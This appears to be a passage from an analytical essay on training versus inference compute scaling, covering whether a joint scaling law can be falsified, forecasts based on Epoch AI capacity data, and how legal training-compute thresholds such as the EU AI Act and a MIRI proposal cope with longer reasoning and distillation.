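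The third version needs an exchange rate between training compute and inference compute. Suppose capability depends on T × I^b, where T is training compute, I is inference compute per answer and b is a constant. A model trained with a tenth of another's compute beats it by using 25 times as much inference compute. The formula fits this result if 25^b is greater than 10, so b must be above 0.72. If the model had lost, any b below 0.72 would have fitted. Researchers who choose b after seeing the result can therefore fit either outcome.

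Suppose that in a second comparison, on the same kind of task, a model trained with a hundredth of the compute loses despite using 1,000 times as much inference compute. Then b must be below 0.67. No value of b fits both results, so this form of the law is wrong for that kind of task.

### Could any result refute the joint version?

Defenders of the joint version can protect it in other ways besides choosing b late. If a small model beats a larger one without much reasoning, they can count the compute that trained the small model's teacher. If that isn't enough, they can also count the compute used for the verifier, the practice attempts in reinforcement learning, or the experiments that led to the final training run. They can also switch to effective compute, which adjusts for an efficiency gain that researchers usually estimate from the scores they want to explain.

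All of these except the last, which is an adjustment, are real uses of compute, and a full count of compute should include them. But if people can add them after seeing which model performed best, the claim that "capability follows total compute" fits any result and can't be used to make forecasts.

This objection defeats the loose version of the scaling hypothesis. A refined version can answer it by specifying in advance which compute counts and then making predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

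| Prediction | Result that would refute it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| An exchange rate measured on some models also holds for new models on the same type of task | The new models miss it by more than the measurement error | No controlled measurement for long chains of thought |
| Each model's score levels off near a token count stated beforehand | The score keeps rising well past that count, or stops far short of it | Scores level off in data on released models, but later for newer models |
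| At every token budget, the larger of two similarly trained models scores higher | The smaller model repeatedly leads by more than chance | Nearly all comparisons favour the larger model |

Researchers also have to fix the types of task beforehand. If they could create a new type for every benchmark where the prediction was wrong, the exchange rate would again fit any result. Competition mathematics and health advice clearly need different exchange rates, since longer reasoning helped gpt-oss-20b much more on mathematics. A sensible way to divide tasks might be by whether a program can check the answer and whether the task mostly requires calculation or recall.

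The prediction about levelling off is trivially true unless it includes a number, because no score can rise above 100 per cent. Anyone who makes it also has to explain why newer models benefit from larger budgets, as AISI found in cybersecurity.

The first prediction matters most for forecasting. If exchange rates varied as much within a type of task as between types, the joint version would reduce to the claim that both kinds of compute often help, which is true but no use for predicting the next model's score.

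### Do data, training methods and verifiers explain the gains?

A rival view is that developers improved their data, training methods and verifiers, and compute grew at the same time because they could afford more of it. Several people defend parts of this view. Millidge argues that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress is really better data. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Tenobrus, a commentator at METR, who thinks that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently, not from having more of it.

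Mowshowitz himself notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining loss, so most of the gains up to late 2025 must have come from post-training and reasoning. These claims are narrower than the full rival view, because efficiency still means using compute well, and reasoning also uses compute.

The loss figures come from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The post reports log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss in the pretraining laws. OpenAI measures it on text kept out of training, before post-training begins. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is below 0.8 for the newest models. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from about 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to about 40 per cent for GPT-4 and more than 45 per cent for the newest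 models.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's models over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, loss would fall less in three years than it did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

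The slow period partly supports the rival view. Capability rose quickly while pretraining loss hardly changed, so pretraining scale can't explain most of the gains in those years. But the fast period makes it hard to claim that pretraining has stopped mattering. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as confirmation that pretraining still improves models.

But the curve doesn't show whether compute or better methods caused the acceleration. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the speedup mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to AI automating the work. The test text also comes from OpenAI's own code, so a model trained on more code could predict it better without improving as much elsewhere.

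Controlled comparisons, which add compute while keeping everything else the same, give more direct evidence that compute contributes to the gains rather than only accompanying them. GPT-6 Astra's score on the Artificial Analysis index rises from 43 at low effort to 57 at maximum effort, with the same data and training. In the experiments behind the pretraining laws, loss also fell as researchers used more compute with the same methods.

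Other experiments show that extra compute can achieve little without a good method for using it. When Brown and colleagues gave a small Llama model 100 times as many attempts at mathematics problems, its accuracy hardly rose, because they had no reliable way to pick out the correct answers.

The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because the benefit of extra compute depends on the data, method and verifier. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that the advantage of some newer training methods grows with scale. The shares of progress assigned to compute and to methods will therefore depend on which the researcher changes first, as in Ord's analysis of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

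### Two forecasts for the next two years

The choice between the second and third versions affects forecasts. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of four- to sixfold. A forecaster who tracks only training compute would expect it to grow about 25-fold in two years, with a range of 16- to 36-fold.

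A forecast that includes inference requires two more numbers, the growth in compute per answer and the exchange rate between inference and pretraining compute. Ord (2025) draws on Villalobos and Atkinson in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* to estimate that a tenfold increase in inference compute can improve performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

Figures for the growth in compute per answer are harder to find. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, an Epoch AI analysis from November 2026, seems to offer one. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long, multi-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold. Arithmetic capacity, measured as the chips' peak speed in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold.

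The two figures differ because of memory. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. A chip that waits less for data can serve more users even if its peak arithmetic speed is the same. For a given model running at a given speed, serving 4.6 times as many requests means generating 4.6 times as many tokens, so the larger figure is the better guide to long agentic tasks. The smaller figure suits work that depends mainly on arithmetic.

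Neither figure measures how much anyone used the chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes how Epoch AI modelled the capacity of all AI chips sold to date, for requests with 262,000 tokens already in memory and about 1,000 new ones to process. The 90 per cent range for annual growth is 4.2- to 5.1-fold and reflects uncertainty about which chips companies sold. The index ignores differences in software, and when Epoch AI checked it with the Kimi K3 model, Nvidia's GB300 chip achieved only about half the predicted output. Epoch AI expects growth to slow, because chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth in the total.

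Total capacity and compute per answer grow at the same rate only if the number of requests stays the same. The table shows how much this assumption matters. It converts both kinds of growth into equivalent increases in training compute, using Ord's range for the exchange rate.

| Use of new inference capacity | Growth in compute per answer, per year | Equivalent growth in training compute over two years |
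|---|---|---|
| All of it serves more requests | None | 25 times |
| It divides evenly between more requests and longer answers | 2.1 times | 52 to 115 times |
| All of it goes to longer answers | 4.6 times | 107 to 529 times |

If capacity grew only 3.3-fold in the second year, the last row would fall to about 90 to 380 times. The table also leaves out better training methods, which would raise every row.

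The last row is probably too high. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* warned that a compute shortage was likely if trends continued. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Much of the new capacity may therefore go to serving more requests. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the most capable systems, with everyday users moving to smaller models. A forecaster would then need one estimate for customers who can pay for long reasoning and another for everyone else.

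The training-only forecast also faces a limit. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, its share of the new capacity will double every year, which can't continue indefinitely.

The forecasts also differ on which tasks should improve. If extra compute goes into training, scores should rise on both competition mathematics and health advice. If it goes into longer answers, mathematics scores should rise much more than health advice scores. Comparing progress on the two kinds of task would test the forecasts better than a combined index would.

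Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart and colleagues note that this score is above the earlier trend for reasoning models but is a single data point. Without an estimate of the model's training compute, outsiders can't tell which forecast the record supports.

Pretraining loss offers a third basis for forecasts. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematics problems after the company upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. OpenAI expects further major capabilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach that range about five to six months after the 0.76 model. The company does not know what the new capabilities will be, so forecasters can use this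 method to predict when a model will reach a given loss, but not what it will be able to do.

### Training-compute limits in law

Forecasters can track several quantities, but a legal threshold has to specify which one counts. Training compute has practical advantages because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and it stays the same however people later use the model. If the threshold were based on compute per answer, whether a model crossed it would depend on each user's settings.

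The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs poses "systemic risk", which brings additional duties. A US executive order under President Biden, since rescinded, required companies to report on models above 10²⁶ FLOPs.

MIRI's Technical Governance Team has proposed much lower limits as part of an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. As Ruiloba Portilla describes the proposal, it would require approval and oversight for training runs above 10²² FLOPs, and ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOPs and post-training above 10²³ FLOPs.

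The next table applies the limits on training runs to existing models, as if a developer repeated each run under the new rules. The figures for the gpt-oss models are rough and based on Epoch AI's finding that the smaller one took about as much training compute as GPT-3, and the larger one about nine times as much.

| Model | Training compute in FLOPs | EU threshold | MIRI team's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
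| gpt-oss-20b | About 3 × 10²³ | Below | Needs approval |
| Chinchilla | 5.9 × 10²³ | Below | Needs approval |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 3 × 10²⁴ | Below | Prohibited |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Below | Prohibited |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | Above | Prohibited |

The proposed 10²⁴ limit would separate the two gpt-oss models. At high effort they score within a point of each other on AIME 2025, but the larger one leads by 15 points on HealthBench. The limit would also treat Chinchilla the same as gpt-oss-20b, a newer and far stronger model.

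### Does inference scaling undermine the thresholds?

Ord argues that longer reasoning weakens the link between training compute and dangerous capabilities. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. A regulator who looked only at training compute would underestimate that model's capabilities.

Ord's example assumes that four orders of magnitude of inference compute can replace three of training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson reported a similar rate, with one to two orders of magnitude of inference compute replacing each order of training compute. But they expected combined methods to save at most two or three orders of magnitude of training compute when answers are hard to check. Ruiloba Portilla's estimate from released models covers only one order of magnitude. Ord's example is therefore possible,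 but it applies the rate well beyond the range covered by the best evidence for long reasoning.

Someone who needs only a few answers could use much more compute on each one and still use little compared with training. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs normally uses 10¹⁴ per answer. Producing 10,000 answers with 10,000 times as much compute each would take 10²² FLOPs, a hundredth of the training compute. Ord notes that such a user could concentrate on a small number of important tasks. For some tasks, such as finding a way to make a weapon, one good answer may be enough.

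Ruiloba Portilla replies that training compute still limits performance. In his data, models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget, and scores levelled off in every release period. If each model has such a limit, passing it requires more training compute, so a ban on large training runs would restrict what anyone could achieve through longer reasoning.

This reply is reasonable for present models on average, but it has two weaknesses. First, the limit changes as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, which is Ho's best guess, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOPs two years from now could match one of 10²⁶ today. A fixed threshold would therefore allow steadily more capable models even if the models didn't reason for longer.

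Second, the limit is least certain for tasks whose answers are easy to check. Villalobos and Atkinson expected the trade-off to be widest for these tasks and named hacking as a possible example. AISI has since found that the best models' cyber abilities keep improving at large token budgets. A threshold meant partly to control cyberattacks may therefore be least effective against them.

### Using inference to make training data

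Ord's other argument concerns inference during training. A developer can let a model reason at length, then train a new model on its best answers. If the new model gives equally good answers with less reasoning, the developer can repeat the process. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification.

To learn Go, AlphaGo Zero played 25,000 games against itself in each round, using search to choose its moves, then learned to predict those moves and the winners of the games. After 40 days and 29 million games, its estimated Elo rating was 5,185 with search. Without search it was 3,055, about the level of a professional player. Most of its strength without search came from inference compute used during training.

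Language models may not improve so steadily, because most of their tasks lack Go's exact rules and clear winner. Ord acknowledges that the process might level off quickly, take too long or work only in fields such as mathematics and programming. As of October 2025, he had not seen any AI company use it successfully for language models.

Under the EU rules, as Ord describes them, inference used during training counts as training compute, so the process would bring a model closer to the threshold instead of helping a company avoid it. Ord worries that the duties apply only once a company puts the model on the EU market, so it could improve a model internally through many rounds without outsiders knowing.

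Limits on post-training compute are also harder to design when a model learns from a separate teacher. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 used about six times as much compute as the MIRI team's limit would allow. The same stage for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than a thousandth of the limit, because the model had already learned from o3-mini's reasoning. A limit that counts only the student's compute would therefore restrict DeepSeek much more than Microsoft.

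Ruiloba Portilla finds that making such data is becoming much cheaper. The cost of running a model to reach a given score on the Artificial Analysis index has fallen at a median rate of 73-fold a year. The estimate is unstable, since a weighted average gives 32,000-fold, but only 27-fold without one group of results that includes o1. Lower costs mean companies could afford to produce more training data, but we can't tell from his figures whether they repeat the process.

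### Adjusting the thresholds

Neither writer wants governments to abandon training-compute thresholds. Ord expects the most capable models to keep using large amounts of training compute, and those models can also reason for longer. He suggests lowering the threshold, perhaps to 10²⁴ FLOPs, for models whose post-training prepares them for heavy inference, while keeping it at 10²⁶ for others. This would cover more reasoning models, but regulators would have to decide which kinds of post-training trigger the lower threshold.

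Regulators could also test capabilities directly. The AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, may designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, even if it falls below the compute threshold. The EU's code of practice also requires developers to account for inference compute. Capability tests need a large enough reasoning budget, or they will miss abilities that an attacker could get by paying for more tokens. Ord adds that California's law, which uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs, doesn't allow a switch to capability tests.

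Another proposal, from OpenAI, is to base limits on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pachocki wants developers to agree on such limits and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Loss reflects improvements in training efficiency that a FLOP count misses, so Tenobrus considers it a better guide than compute alone, though he doubts it is exactly the right one.

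A limit based on loss would also miss the gains from inference scaling. As The Vanguard USA reports, OpenAI acknowledges that a chain of thought makes models more capable without lowering their loss. Developers test on different text, so a loss of 0.7 at one may not be equivalent to 0.7 at another. A shared limit would need a common test set that no developer had trained on, and a separate test of what the model can do when it reasons for longer.
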